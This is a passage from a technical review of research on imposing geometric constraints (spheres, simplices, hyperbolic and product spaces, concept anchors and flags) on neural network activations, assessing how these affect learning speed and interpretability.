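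The difference is far too large to be chance, but the shape of the solution alone can't explain it. The five corners of a regular simplex are all the same distance from its centre, so they fit on a sphere. So do all 120 permutation tables, because each contains five 1s and so has the same length. With 128 coordinates, the spherical network also had plenty of dimensions. The sphere can hold a representation of S5, so the obstacle must be in how the network computes with it or how training finds it. Yildirim disclaims any fundamental incompatibility in one passage, but later suggests that coset structure is fundamentally incompatible with simple constraints on length.

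### Projection and output scale

The spherical network differed from the ordinary one in several ways. In November 2026, Hampton, Khan and Khan reported 960 runs designed to separate the effects of these differences, in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*. The central experiment used addition modulo 113 and tested all 16 combinations of four settings, each on or off, with ten seeds per combination: projecting activations onto the sphere, giving the read-out directions length one, multiplying the scores by 10, and applying weight decay.

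With weight decay on, networks without projection took 8 to 37 times as long to generalise:

| Read-out directions of length one | Scores multiplied by | Epochs without projection | Epochs with projection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 | 44,100 (2 of 10 runs) | 4,500 | 9.8 |
| No | 10 | 21,900 | 2,760 | 7.9 |
| Yes | 1 | 24,680 | 660 | 37.4 |
| Yes | 10 | 9,420 | 820 | 11.5 |

Projection was neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation. All ten unprojected runs generalised in three of the four rows, and no projected network generalised within 50,000 epochs when both weight decay and normalised read-out directions were absent.

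These ratios don't isolate the effect of the sphere, because projection also changes the output scale. A token's score is the product of four numbers: the multiplier, the length of the activation, the length of the read-out direction, and the cosine of the angle between them. In an unprojected network, a longer activation makes the prediction sharper. Projection fixes that length at one, so it limits how sharp predictions can be as well as constraining the geometry. The output scale has a large effect even among networks on the sphere, which, with weight decay and normalised read-out directions, took 580 epochs with a multiplier of 2 and 5,480 with a multiplier of 50.

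Penalising the length of activations, instead of fixing it, can also help. *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization* (2026) reports that a simple length penalty made networks generalise six times faster on modular arithmetic and 2.3 times faster on three-digit addition. Hampton and colleagues had no success with penalties that pulled activations towards length one, but they point out that the successful penalty pulled them towards the square root of the number of coordinates and was applied elsewhere in the network.

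The full configuration adds a head start, setting some embedding coordinates to sine and cosine waves before training. It was very reliable on one-layer addition modulo 113, succeeding in all 25 runs across five ways of splitting the data, compared with 8 of 25 for the ordinary network. Outside that setting it was fragile:

- **Other tasks.** It succeeded on multiplication in all ten runs, but on subtraction in only one of ten. It also failed in all ten runs on addition modulo 59. These comparisons had no ordinary network alongside.
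- **Deeper networks.** It worked in nine of ten two-layer runs, three of ten with three layers, and none with ten or more. At least nine of ten ordinary networks succeeded at each of those greater depths.
- **Longer training.** In the study with five data splits, all 25 two-layer runs generalised, but only 20 were still above 95% accuracy after 50,000 epochs. The ordinary network ended with 23.

The faster networks didn't have tidier embeddings either. After 50,000 epochs, the variance of the token embeddings was spread over about 80 dimensions in the full configuration, with the five strongest waves explaining 16% of it. In the ordinary network it was spread over 23 dimensions, and the five strongest waves explained 49%, so the number circles would be easier to find there. The two networks also differed in weight decay, which may account for much of this difference.

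### Which built-in features help

Howe (2026), in *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?*, tested constraints that, unlike a sphere, favour particular features. The training loss contained an extra term that pulled together the activations for sums in the same group and pushed the other activations away. The task was addition modulo 97 in a one-layer transformer, and only the grouping changed:

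| Grouping | Example of two sums in one group | Runs that generalised | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 20 + 30 and 10 + 40 | 22 of 30 | 1.25× at the strongest setting |
| Same difference | 30 + 20 and 40 + 30 | 14 of 15 | None |
| Same numbers, swapped | 20 + 30 and 30 + 20 | 15 of 15 | 2.7× |
| Same tens digits | 21 + 43 and 28 + 49 | 1 of 15 | – |
| Random | Any two | 0 of 20 | – |

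Grouping by difference did no harm, even though it suggests the wrong answer. Howe's explanation is that the network can build this grouping, but not the tens-digit grouping, from the waves it needs for addition. The tens-digit groups were orderly and about as large as the groups with the same answer, but they hindered learning almost as much as random groups did. They may not have blocked it entirely, because some of these networks were partly accurate on new examples when training ended.

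This is cleaner evidence for a mismatch than the S5 result, since the task and the network stayed the same and only the prescribed structure differed. It also favours templates based on known symmetries. Someone can make the swapped pairs without having the answers, knowing only that order doesn't matter in addition. But Howe could choose suitable groupings because researchers already knew which waves these networks use, and nobody has comparable knowledge for most features of natural language.

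The constraint worked best when it was temporary. Applying the same-answer grouping for only the first 2,000 of 50,000 epochs led to generalisation in all ten runs, 2.7 times faster than without it. Keeping it throughout training led to generalisation in eight of ten runs, with a speed-up of 1.25 times. Ending the constraint early is a drawback for interpretability, however, because the constraint then can't guarantee the geometry of the finished network.

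Howe also held the overall size of the weights at fixed values. At the best value, ordinary training generalised as fast as training with a helpful grouping. Away from that value, each increase of 10 in weight size slowed ordinary training at least 31-fold and grouped training only 1.22-fold. Controlling weight size can therefore produce the whole gain in speed without prescribing a shape, which adds to the doubt about how much of the sphere's benefit on addition comes from its shape.

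### How far the S5 failure generalises

Yildirim concludes that no single geometric constraint is likely to speed up learning across tasks as varied as those in natural language. That may well be true, but the S5 experiment is limited evidence for it.

Yildirim proposes using such failures as a diagnostic. If a network confined to the sphere fails to learn a task, the task probably lacks circular structure. This inference is the weakest part of the argument, because a run can fail for reasons other than the shape of the solution. Subtraction is a counterexample. It is addition with one rotation reversed, yet Hampton and colleagues' spherical configuration failed on it in nine of ten runs. The task itself may account for some of the difficulty, since only three of Howe's five ordinary networks learned subtraction in time.

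Training settings may explain why the spherical networks failed on S5. The ordinary networks also failed until Yildirim raised the learning rate, and the spherical ones were tested at only one rate that worked for the ordinary ones. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) lists two sets of hyperparameters for a one-block transformer on S5, one that produces grokking and one that doesn't. Hampton and colleagues found that the output scale and weight decay could determine whether a projected network learned addition, but they did not test S5. Yildirim varied weight decay on S5 but kept the output scale at 10.

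Yildirim argues that nGPT succeeds on language because its learned scales and step sizes let the network bypass the constraint where it doesn't fit. Loshchilov and colleagues' 2024 experiments cast doubt on this. When they fixed the scales inside the attention and feed-forward blocks and left a single learned multiplier for the output, the loss rose by only 0.4%. Replacing each set of scales and step sizes with a single learned number raised it by 0.6%. Most of this flexibility was therefore unnecessary, although no version of nGPT was as rigid as Yildirim's network.

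To separate the remaining explanations, a researcher could take a network that has learned S5, rescale its representation to fit the sphere, and continue training under the constraint. If accuracy held up, the sphere would be compatible with the task, and the difficulty would lie in finding the solution. If accuracy collapsed even after tuning the output scale, the case for a conflict between the sphere and the task would be much stronger.

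The results so far indicate only that a hard constraint can greatly speed up one task yet leave the same small network unable to generalise on another, even when the constraint allows the right representation. On S5, the network reached perfect training accuracy but still failed to generalise, so a designer would need to test a whole-space constraint on held-out examples from many kinds of task.

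## Constraints on part of the activation space, and mixed geometries

A constraint that puts every activation on a sphere has to suit every task the network learns. A designer can reduce the risk of a poor fit by constraining only a few directions, or by giving different parts of the activation space different geometries. FoNE took the first approach for numbers, whose values a program can read from the text. Most concepts can't be read from the text this way, so the designer needs labelled examples.

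### Giving red a fixed place

Sparse Concept Anchoring, the method that Fraser and Wielopolski tested on colours, needs very few labels. Besides keeping each compressed colour z, a vector of four or five coordinates, at length one, they added some of these penalties to the reconstruction error:

| Penalty | Formula | Applied to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Average of (zᵢ·zⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over pairs | All colours | Pushes near-duplicates apart |
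| Anchor | 1 − z·v | Labelled colours | Pulls them towards a chosen direction v |
| Subspace | Sum of z² over the other coordinates | Labelled colours | Pulls them into chosen coordinates |
| Anti-anchor | max(0, z·v) | All colours | Pushes them away from v |
| Anti-subspace | Sum of z² over the chosen coordinates | All colours | Clears those coordinates |

Because of the high exponent, the separation penalty is negligible unless two colours have nearly identical representations. It is 0.37 at a cosine similarity of 0.99, but only 0.006 at 0.95.

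The labels were deliberately noisy. Pure red received its label only 8% of the times it appeared, and an orange with full red and half green about 0.8% of the time.

In one version, Fraser and Wielopolski also pulled vivid colours into the plane of the first two coordinates, using about 108 more labels. This plane passes through the centre of the sphere and cuts it in a circle, and the hues formed a colour wheel around that circle. They chose the plane and red's position in it, and the order of the other hues emerged in training. A template for weekdays could work the same way, without target points for all seven days.

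Fraser and Wielopolski removed red in two ways. Subtracting the red component from the activation raised the reconstruction error for red from 0 to 0.28 and left the six other colours they list unharmed. Zeroing the weights of the red coordinate at first also damaged cyan, raising the error to 0.33 for red and 0.34 for cyan. Cyan is red's opposite and probably lay at the negative end of the same axis. The two repulsive penalties later cleared that end.

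These figures come from the most selective of the best runs out of 60. Fraser and Wielopolski measured selectivity by how well a colour's similarity to red predicted the damage (R²). Across runs, R² averaged 0.95 for subtraction, with little variation, but 0.86 for zeroing the weights, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Permanent deletion is therefore less dependable than it appears from the best run.

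The penalties also compete, since the repulsive ones push red away from where the anchor pulls it. Fraser and Wielopolski solved this by clearing the axis first and strengthening the anchor later. They tuned this schedule by watching the geometry develop, and found no fixed weights that worked well. Tuning this way is feasible for a network that trains in 1,500 steps, but would take a lot of compute for a large language model.

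### Red in a transformer

A follow-up experiment in 2026 applied the anchor and anti-subspace penalties to small transformers that completed equations such as "red + blue = purple". The vocabulary had 216 colours, each represented by an arbitrary token, and activations had 64 coordinates and length one. The models saw only equations, but linear probes could recover the cube of red, green and blue values from their embeddings even without anchoring.

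Anchoring barely affected task performance, changing the share of exactly correct answers by at most 0.02 in every anchored version. The activations of unanchored models were nearly at right angles to each coordinate axis, so reserving one axis removed little from them.

Placing red on the chosen axis was harder than preserving accuracy. With the anchor penalty alone, red moved to the axis, but other colours moved with it. Adding the anti-subspace penalty restored the separation. The labels, which covered about 0.12% of training lines, caused a second failure because they marked whole equations. The anchor penalty therefore applied equally to every token of a labelled equation, so when the first colour was red, even the activations for "+" and "=" pointed along the red axis.

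The researchers replaced the average over tokens with a soft minimum, which concentrates the pull on the activations already closest to the axis. Most of the alignment then stayed at the red token. Reddish colours lay partly along the axis, and other colours were about as far from it as in unanchored models. The alignment followed a more S-shaped curve than the target the researchers had scored it against, and they don't know which curve would be best.

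They had not yet tried steering or deletion, so the experiment shows that the model represents red along the axis but not that it uses the axis to mix colours. If the model also represents red elsewhere, clearing the axis would leave the answers unchanged.

### Why a model would use its flags

Ye and Cui found evidence that a much larger model, the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-Mini, uses its reserved coordinates. They reserved one to four coordinates at every layer for each of five concepts. The other coordinates had ample room for the same information, so the model could have satisfied the penalty by storing correct flags in the reserved coordinates without using them.

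The training data were about 50,000 synthetic texts, roughly 100 million tokens. The label depended on whether writing the text required knowledge of a concept, so an answer about the world's most popular pet counted as "dogs" even if the word never appeared. Once Ye and Cui stopped writing in the correct flags by hand, they added the penalty

average over layers and reserved coordinates of (h − ĥ)²

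where h is the coordinate's actual value and ĥ is its target, a fixed positive number if the concept is active and zero otherwise. The weight of the penalty rose gradually. After training, the flags were reliable from the fifth layer onward.

Forcing flags on or off changed what the model wrote. With "animals" on and "dogs" off, a request for a funny story produced one about an owl and a squirrel. With "animals" off and "food" on, the model answered a question about its favourite animal by discussing cuisine. Ye and Cui give these as examples without a success rate, so it is unclear how often forcing a flag works.

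They attribute the dependence to efficiency, arguing that a second copy of a feature wastes space once a reliable one exists. To test this, they compared probes on the original model with probes on the trained model's unreserved coordinates. Probe accuracy fell from 77.8% to 59.7% for cats but only from 97.5% to 93.2% for programming. For finance, a control concept with no flag, it fell from 87.0% to 85.4%.

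The drops fit the efficiency argument, but the control is imperfect because finance was not one of the concepts the synthetic texts were built around. Training on the same texts without flags would separate the effect of the flags from the effect of the data. The model's use of the flags also has a simpler explanation. While Ye and Cui were still writing in the correct flags, the flags revealed the topic of the coming text, so using them directly improved the model's predictions. The high score for programming also shows that the model had not discarded its other copies.

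Ye and Cui measured task performance only by perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity rose as they reserved more coordinates, which suggests that flags can be added for a short list of concepts without much loss of performance, but not for everything a model has learned.

### Penalties on spread

A penalty can also shape activations without being tied to a specific concept. In *GeoLAN*, Pan and Woodard (2026) fine-tuned three Gemma-3 models and Llama-3-8B with two such penalties. Their motivation was the common observation that activations cluster in a narrow cone, with most of their variance along a few directions.

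The first penalty scales activations to length one, projects them onto random directions, and compares the variance along each direction with 1/d, where d is the number of coordinates:

(variance along u − 1/d)², averaged over random directions u

In two dimensions, the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have a variance of 0.5 along every direction, so they incur no penalty. The vectors (1, 0), (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) have a variance of only 0.01 along the first axis and 0.18 along the second.

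The second penalty applies to attention. If every token attends only to the first one, all rows of the attention matrix are the same and the matrix has a single significant component. The penalty is lower when each head's attention pattern is spread over more components.

Pan and Woodard compared GeoLAN with ordinary fine-tuning, averaging over four random seeds. The p-value is the probability of an accuracy difference at least as large arising by chance:

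| Model | MMLU accuracy, ordinary | MMLU accuracy, GeoLAN | p-value | Last-layer variance in the top ten directions, ordinary → GeoLAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 24.55% | 25.10% | 0.40 | 84.5% → 85.3% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 59.20% | 59.95% | 0.17 | 88.7% → 88.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 62.35% | 62.50% | 0.78 | 32.7% → 32.4% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 72.90% | 72.10% | 0.07 | 97.8% → 97.6% |

None of the accuracy changes is statistically significant, and the geometry hardly changed. Pan and Woodard report that crowding fell significantly for Llama relative to ordinary fine-tuning (p = 0.027), but in their detailed results that p-value is for a comparison with a second baseline that had no weight decay. The p-value for the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is 0.22.

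The formula may explain the small effects. Llama-3-8B's activations have 4,096 coordinates, so even if all the activations collapsed to a single point, the first penalty would be 1/4,096², or about 0.00000006 per layer. Training multiplies this by 0.001. Unless the code rescales the penalty, it is far too small relative to the prediction loss to affect training much, and any real effect probably came from the attention penalty.

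In the 1B model, crowding increased slightly. Pan and Woodard attribute this to a conflict with superposition. They argue that a small model has to pack several concepts into shared directions, and that a penalty that spreads activations out interferes with the packing. The evidence for this is thin, because the increase has a p-value of 0.23 and accuracy was already at chance on a four-option test, so it could not reveal any harm.

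The explanation is plausible in one respect. Superposition generally benefits from spreading directions out, but Prieto and colleagues found that a network with too few coordinates does better when the directions for correlated words overlap. A penalty strong enough to remove that overlap could therefore hurt a small model most. GeoLAN's effects were too weak to test this. Its calculations slowed training by 15% to 20%.

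### Why trees suit hyperbolic space

The idea behind mixed geometries is that different structures in the data need different kinds of space. A flat space suits a grid and a sphere suits a cycle. The usual choice for a hierarchy is hyperbolic space, where the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre.

Take a tree in which every node has two children, and place each level one unit further from the root. Level n has 2ⁿ nodes, spread around a circle of radius n. In a flat plane, the circle's circumference is 2πn. In a hyperbolic plane with curvature −1 it is 2π sinh(n), where sinh(n) = (eⁿ − e⁻ⁿ)/2. The space per node is then:

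| Level | Nodes | Flat plane | Hyperbolic plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.14 | 3.69 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.36 | 7.87 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.98 | 14.6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.06 | 67.6 |

A branching hierarchy runs out of room in a flat plane but not in a hyperbolic one. Nickel and Kiela used this in early work to embed WordNet's hierarchy with much less distortion than flat space allowed, according to *Real-Time Hybrid Retrieval in Hyperbolic Space for Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Edge Devices* (2026). The advantage is greatest in few dimensions, but a language model has thousands, and Nava and Wyart found that ordinary flat embeddings already separate the branches of WordNet.

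It is not clear how tree-like a language model's activations are. In *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this on sets of four points. Four points can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of two distances. In a tree, the two largest sums are always equal. The score is half the gap between those two sums, divided by the largest distance, so a perfect tree scores 0 and the corners of a square score 0.29. Yang and colleagues report that middle layers are the least tree-like and that final layers are more tree-like. But the triangle inequality keeps this score at or below 0.5, while their medians reach 0.996, so the published numbers must come from some other calculation. Until somebody resolves the discrepancy, these numbers are a poor basis for choosing a geometry.

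### HELM and its flat rivals

He, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *HELM*, trained language models that work in hyperbolic space throughout. Each activation has one extra coordinate, which the others determine:

extra coordinate = √(sum of the other coordinates squared − 1/K)

Here K is the curvature, a negative number. With K = −1, the coordinates (3, 4) get an extra coordinate of √26, or about 5.1. The constraint lets the other coordinates take any values, but it changes how the model measures distance, and that distance determines how strongly tokens attend to one another.

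The main version of HELM is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of several feed-forward blocks. Each expert has its own curvature, initially between −0.1 and −2. The model rescales the activation to fit the expert's space, then scales the output back. He and colleagues chose this design because estimates of the curvature around token embeddings in existing models were mostly negative but varied widely. All the experts are hyperbolic, so HELM has no flat or spherical parts.

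They trained HELM and flat models on the same 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and averaged accuracy over five multiple-choice tests:

| Design | Parameters | Flat | One curvature | Several curvatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without experts | 115 million | 23.3% | 24.0% | – |
| With experts | 120 million | 22.8% | 23.7% | 24.2% |
| With experts | 1 billion | 23.9% | – | 24.9% |

HELM has the higher average in every comparison, but guessing would score about 24%, since one test has five options per question and the others generally have four. All seven averages are within about 1.2 percentage points of that score. Differences this small can come from a preference for one answer letter, so they are weak evidence of better reasoning. Prediction loss would be a more sensitive measure for models this small.

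Byrman, Das and colleagues (2026) give a further reason for doubt in *How Hyperbolic Are Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models?* They retrained four image-text model designs that map their final activations into hyperbolic space and learn the curvature. In the smaller versions, whose curvature they plotted, the curvature reached the flattest permitted value within the first tenth of training. One design had 64 separate hyperbolic spaces, and all 64 curvatures ended at that value. Removing the map after training changed average classification accuracy by at most 0.09 percentage points.

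Byrman and colleagues also trained flat versions from scratch, and these matched the hyperbolic ones. The flat versions even placed general concepts closer to the centre than specific ones, which is the feature that is supposed to make hyperbolic models readable. That order must therefore come from something the two versions share, most likely the penalties that encourage a hierarchy. HELM uses hyperbolic operations in every layer, so the result may not carry over to it, but it should be tested against the same kind of flat control.

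Using hyperbolic space for only part of a model may work better than using it throughout. *HypRAG* (2026) compares text encoders for document search and reports that one with both hyperbolic and flat components scored higher than a fully hyperbolic encoder and a flat one.

### Choosing the mix in advance

The general form of a mixed geometry is a product space, which divides the coordinates into blocks and gives each block its own geometry. A model could store months in a spherical block, animals in a hyperbolic one and temperatures in a flat one. The transformers that Shai and colleagues trained on several independent processes learned a product of triangles and discs without an imposed constraint.

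A designer has to choose the blocks before training. Li, Mukuta and colleagues (2026) calculate in *SL(n) Representation Learning* that 64 dimensions can be divided into flat, hyperbolic and spherical blocks in more than 11 billion ways, even if the strength of each curvature is fixed. Learning the curvatures doesn't remove the need to choose, because the number and size of the blocks remain fixed.

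Li and colleagues also object that the curvatures of separate blocks can't interact. Some data are hierarchical and cyclic in the same respect, and a product space has to split that structure into independent parts. They instead propose a single space of matrices with determinant 1, which has positive, zero and negative curvature at every point. On KEGG, a biological network, it reduced average distortion by 44.3% relative to the best competing geometry. They tested it on networks of this kind and on the order of items in image captions, but not on the activations of a language model.

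With the matrix space, the designer doesn't have to choose blocks, but no set of coordinates belongs to one kind of structure. It therefore loses the main attraction of a product space for interpretability, where a researcher studying months could at least start with the spherical block.

### What the designs fix, cost and offer

Anchors and flags make activations easier to interpret than the designs that constrain the most coordinates do, because they tie labelled examples to particular coordinates. HELM changes the geometry of the whole model and GeoLAN adds penalties at every layer, but neither assigns a concept to a known location in the activation space.

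| Design | What it fixes | Cost | What a reader gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Concept Anchoring | A direction or plane for each chosen concept | Almost no loss of accuracy in a small transformer, but hand-tuned schedules in the colour networks | A known location, with clean deletion shown only for colour networks |
| Ye and Cui's flags | One to four coordinates per concept, at every layer | Perplexity up 1% with 16 coordinates and 11% with 128 | Visible switches that affect the output, but other copies may remain |
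| GeoLAN | The overall spread of activations and attention | Training 15–20% slower | No known locations, and little measured change in geometry |
| HELM | The rule for distance throughout the model | Special versions of most standard operations | No known locations |
| Product space | The type and size of every block | A choice among billions of combinations | A place to start looking, if features settle in the intended blocks |

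## Where a single imposed geometry would conflict with the shapes models learn

Models represent weekdays as a loop, temperatures as a line, character counts as a rippled curve, and beliefs about three hidden states as a triangle. This variety suggests that any single geometry imposed on a whole model would be wrong for most of its features. The argument is weak if the concern is whether the imposed geometry has room for these shapes, but stronger if the concern is what positions mean and how features combine.

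### Fitting a small shape into a large one

A sphere contains no straight lines, but it can hold the same information as a line if the model has one spare coordinate. Suppose a model represents cold, mild and hot as −0.6, 0 and 0.6 along one direction. Adding a second coordinate, √(1 − x²), gives (−0.6, 0.8), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length one. The first coordinate hasn't changed, so a linear probe can still recover the temperature from it. The same method works for any shape that fits inside a ball of radius one. It slightly distorts steering, because a straight step halfway from mild to hot, rescaled to length one, has a first coordinate of 0.32 instead of 0.30.

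A circle also fits inside a simplex. Give the day at angle θ the three coordinates

(1 + cos θ)/3, (1 + cos(θ − 120°))/3, (1 + cos(θ − 240°))/3

The three coordinates are never negative and always add up to one. With Monday at 0°, Monday is (0.67, 0.17, 0.17) and Tuesday is (0.54, 0.46, 0.00). The seven days lie on a circle of radius 0.41.

So neither constraint rules out the learned shapes. Training may still fail to find a shape that fits, as it did for spherical networks trained on permutations. As with the Bloch Walk disc, the simplex coordinates would not be probabilities, so the simplex would not serve its purpose.

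### Corners or a circle

Giving each weekday its own corner makes the coordinates readable again, but it changes the distances. Here both shapes have radius 1:

| | Circle | Simplex with seven corners |
|---|---|---|
| Monday to Tuesday | 0.87 | 1.53 |
| Monday to Wednesday | 1.56 | 1.53 |
| Monday to Thursday | 1.95 | 1.53 |
| Dimensions used | 2 | 6 |

A later layer could still rebuild the calendar order from the simplex, because a linear map can send the simplex's seven corners to any seven points, including those on the circle. But that layer's weights would have to store that order. On the circle, Monday and Tuesday have a cosine similarity of 0.62, so much of what a layer learns about one day carries over to its neighbours. On the simplex, every pair of days has the same similarity, −0.17.

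The circle has the opposite weakness, because it cannot represent most kinds of uncertainty. If a model represents a belief as a weighted average of the seven days' positions on a unit circle, an even split between Monday and Thursday is 0.22 from the centre, in the direction halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. A belief that gives Tuesday and Wednesday 23% each and every other day about 11% has the same position. Later layers could not use position in the plane to distinguish these beliefs, which are far apart on the simplex.

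Neither a template with separate corners nor a circular one quite matches what Llama learned. Gupta and colleagues found seven discrete states, as the corner template would have, but arranged in calendar order around a loop, as on a circle.

### Features that share a fixed total

Most tokens have many features at once. In flat space, a model can add these features without changing their strengths. If one feature is (1, 0) and another is (0, 1), their sum is (1, 1), and each still has strength 1. If the model's activations must lie on a sphere of radius one, the sum has to shrink to (0.71, 0.71). A neuron that activates when the first feature exceeds 0.8 would then not activate, only because an unrelated feature is present.

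This effect is large when an activation contains few features and gets smaller as the number grows. With 100 equally strong features at right angles, each has strength 0.1000, and adding one more lowers that to 0.0995. A network can also keep one constant component in every activation and measure the others against it, since rescaling leaves ratios unchanged. Ordinary transformers already rescale activations before each block reads them, so the features in each block's input shrink in the same way, but the residual stream keeps their original strengths.

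A single simplex has a worse problem because its weights must sum to one. If the text is about both Monday and Paris, each of those corners gets a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0.5 for Monday could then mean either that Monday is only half likely or that Monday is certain and something else is also present. A separate simplex for each feature would remove the ambiguity, but the model would then have many small constraints instead of a single geometry.

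### Reading tools that assume a geometry

The tools that researchers use to read activations provide direct evidence of mismatch. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) showed that every SAE design assumes a geometry. An SAE computes a raw score for each dictionary direction, then adjusts the scores to fit a permitted set. ReLU permits any scores that aren't negative, and TopK permits at most k non-zero scores. These rules determine the region of activation space where a direction can be active, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary for ReLU and its variant JumpReLU, and a set of wedges for TopK.

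Suppose three concepts lie in the same direction from the origin, at distances 1, 2 and 3. A one-sided boundary can't isolate the concept at 2, because any region it defines that includes 2 also includes 1 or 3. A wedge that starts at the origin can't isolate it either, because all three concepts lie at the same angle.

Hindupur and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on clusters of points in two dimensions. They scored each SAE by F1, which is 1 when a dictionary direction is active for all of a concept's points and no others. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs reached 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but no more than 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate. In a second test, five clusters occupied 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension,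 so no small k worked for all five.

They then designed an SAE for both problems. SpaDE measures the squared distance from an activation to each of many learned reference points, negates these distances, and moves the result to the nearest point of a simplex. With a scaling factor of 1, squared distances of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.5 become (0.6, 0.4, 0). The number of non-zero entries can vary, so complicated concepts can use more. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both kinds of cluster. Some of its directions also matched parts of speech perfectly in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and some matched a few of ten image classes in the vision model DINOv2.

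SpaDE's success on the clusters is unsurprising because its designers chose the clusters' properties, so the failures of the standard designs are more informative. Hindupur and colleagues don't present SpaDE as a universal tool. It assumes that distance separates concepts, and they studied only concepts that exclude one another.

However, it is uncertain whether findings about reading a geometry apply to imposing one. An SAE is fitted to fixed activations, whereas a network in training can rearrange its activations to suit a constraint. A mismatch that makes an interpretability tool miss a concept might therefore do such a network little harm.

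### A template for each feature

Models can adapt to an imposed geometry, as Phi-3-Mini did when it came to rely on its fixed flags. A designer also doesn't have to choose one shape for everything. Bhalla and colleagues, like Engels and colleagues, treat an activation as a sum of features that each have their own small part of the space. They make this a working assumption without claiming that real networks satisfy it, but the separate belief subspaces that Shai and colleagues found in small transformers come close to doing so. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) builds a reading tool on the same assumption, giving each feature a block of dimensions instead of a single direction. If features are arranged this way, a circle for weekdays and a simplex for a hidden state would hardly affect each other.

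The number of dimensions in a model limits how many templates it can hold, though not severely. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports that five dimensions capture most of the multi-dimensional features that one of its methods found at layer 18 of Qwen 3.5. If each template occupied a five-dimensional block, Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 dimensions would fit 819 blocks at exact right angles to one another. A model has far more features than that, so the blocks would have to overlap, as directions already do in superposition.

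Deciding what to put in the blocks is harder, because the same work found a long tail of more complicated shapes, and most of these have no named concept or labelled examples to build a template from. A designer could impose templates only on the concepts that researchers already understand. That would avoid the conflict, but it would do little to make the other concepts readable.

### When the context changes the shape

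A concept may also have more than one shape. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) told models in the prompt that the days of the week followed a new order, such as one beginning Wednesday, Monday, and that the normal order no longer applied. For each day, they averaged the activations recorded just before the model answered. They then calculated the rank correlation between the distances separating these averages and the distances between days in each order. In the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, the correlation was 0.87 with the new order and −0.03 with the calendar order. Months and clock hours gave similar results.

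The prompt could also change the kind of shape. When it arranged the seven days as a family tree, the ring disappeared and the days were ordered by their depth in the tree, with a correlation of 0.67. A template that held the days on a circle at this position would have conflicted with that ordering.

David and Fomin also tested whether the model uses the new order. When they replaced the activation at one day's token with another day's, the answer changed to the day that follows the substitute. The answer followed the redefined order in every case under the redefined week, and the calendar under the normal week. The model therefore takes the day's identity from its token and applies whichever order is in force. As they acknowledge, this doesn't show that the model uses the new ring to find the answer. The effect is limited to capable models. Llama-3.1-8B barely formed the new order, and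 a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model kept the calendar order.

A template is safer at the day's own token, where Gemma's activation still had the calendar order. The new order appeared only towards the end of the sentence. Two orders can also coexist. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) taught a model a new arrangement of the days through examples instead of a stated rule. The calendar ring stayed in the first two principal components, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. A template confined to two directions would have left room for the new ring.

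Simple directions can change as well. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can later be represented as non-factual, and vice versa. The changes affected topics relevant to the conversation, while general knowledge mostly did not change. Steering along one direction could also have very different effects at different points in the conversation. A designer who reserved a direction for "true" would have to decide whether it means true in the world or true in the conversation.

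### The nearest experiments

Todd and colleagues came closest to testing several templates at once. Besides the helix for line breaks, they froze Llama-3.1-8B and trained a small set of added weights on questions such as "What month is four months after June?" The full set of questions had steps of up to 95 months, but training used only those whose sum (the month's number plus the step) was at most 24. As with the helix, the loss did not use the answers and pulled average activations towards targets, which here were eight sets of circles at layer 18, one for each pairing of a number (the starting month or the step) with a period (2, 5, 10 or 20).

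They compared this with ordinary training on the answers and with several other targets:

| Training target | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36.3% |
| The right answers | 71.9% |
| Circles | 73.3% |
| The model's own averages, spread further apart | 61.9% |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 60.5% |
| Circles in random directions | 28.4% |
| Circles with the numbers shuffled | 10.2% |

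The circles did as well as ordinary training. Both methods reached 62.8% when Todd and colleagues chose the settings on a separate range of sums. The 73.3% figure comes from the best of many settings.

The result most directly relevant to the claim of conflict is that a line, the wrong shape for these numbers, still produced about two-thirds of the improvement. Marking the right quantities mattered more than giving them the right shape, although the line also used different directions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shape. Putting the right shape in the wrong place, or assigning the wrong numbers to it, made the model worse than before.

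With more than six periods as templates, accuracy fell below the 63.0% achieved with period 2 alone. The extra circles may have interfered with each other, or the model may barely use them.

Todd and colleagues trained the helix into a separate copy of the model. Its average line-break error was 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 for ordinary training. The helix also reduced accuracy from 65.4% to 62.5% on MMLU and from 52.5% to 49.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The circles for months had no such side effects, so one template's side effects are a poor guide to another's.

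Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, used a penalty to impose a different shape. Their models had to learn whether "left" or "right" was correct for each of four nonsense words, while a hidden rule occasionally reversed all the answers. A model that infers the reversal from one mistake can answer the other words correctly at once. The penalty arranged the task's eight conditions like the corners of a box, so that changing the hidden rule moved the activation in the same direction regardless of the response and reward. The share of sessions that showed this inference rose from 16.2% to 43.2%, though ordinary training on the task reached 76.1%. The penalty worked best in the middle and upper layers and had little effect in the lower ones.

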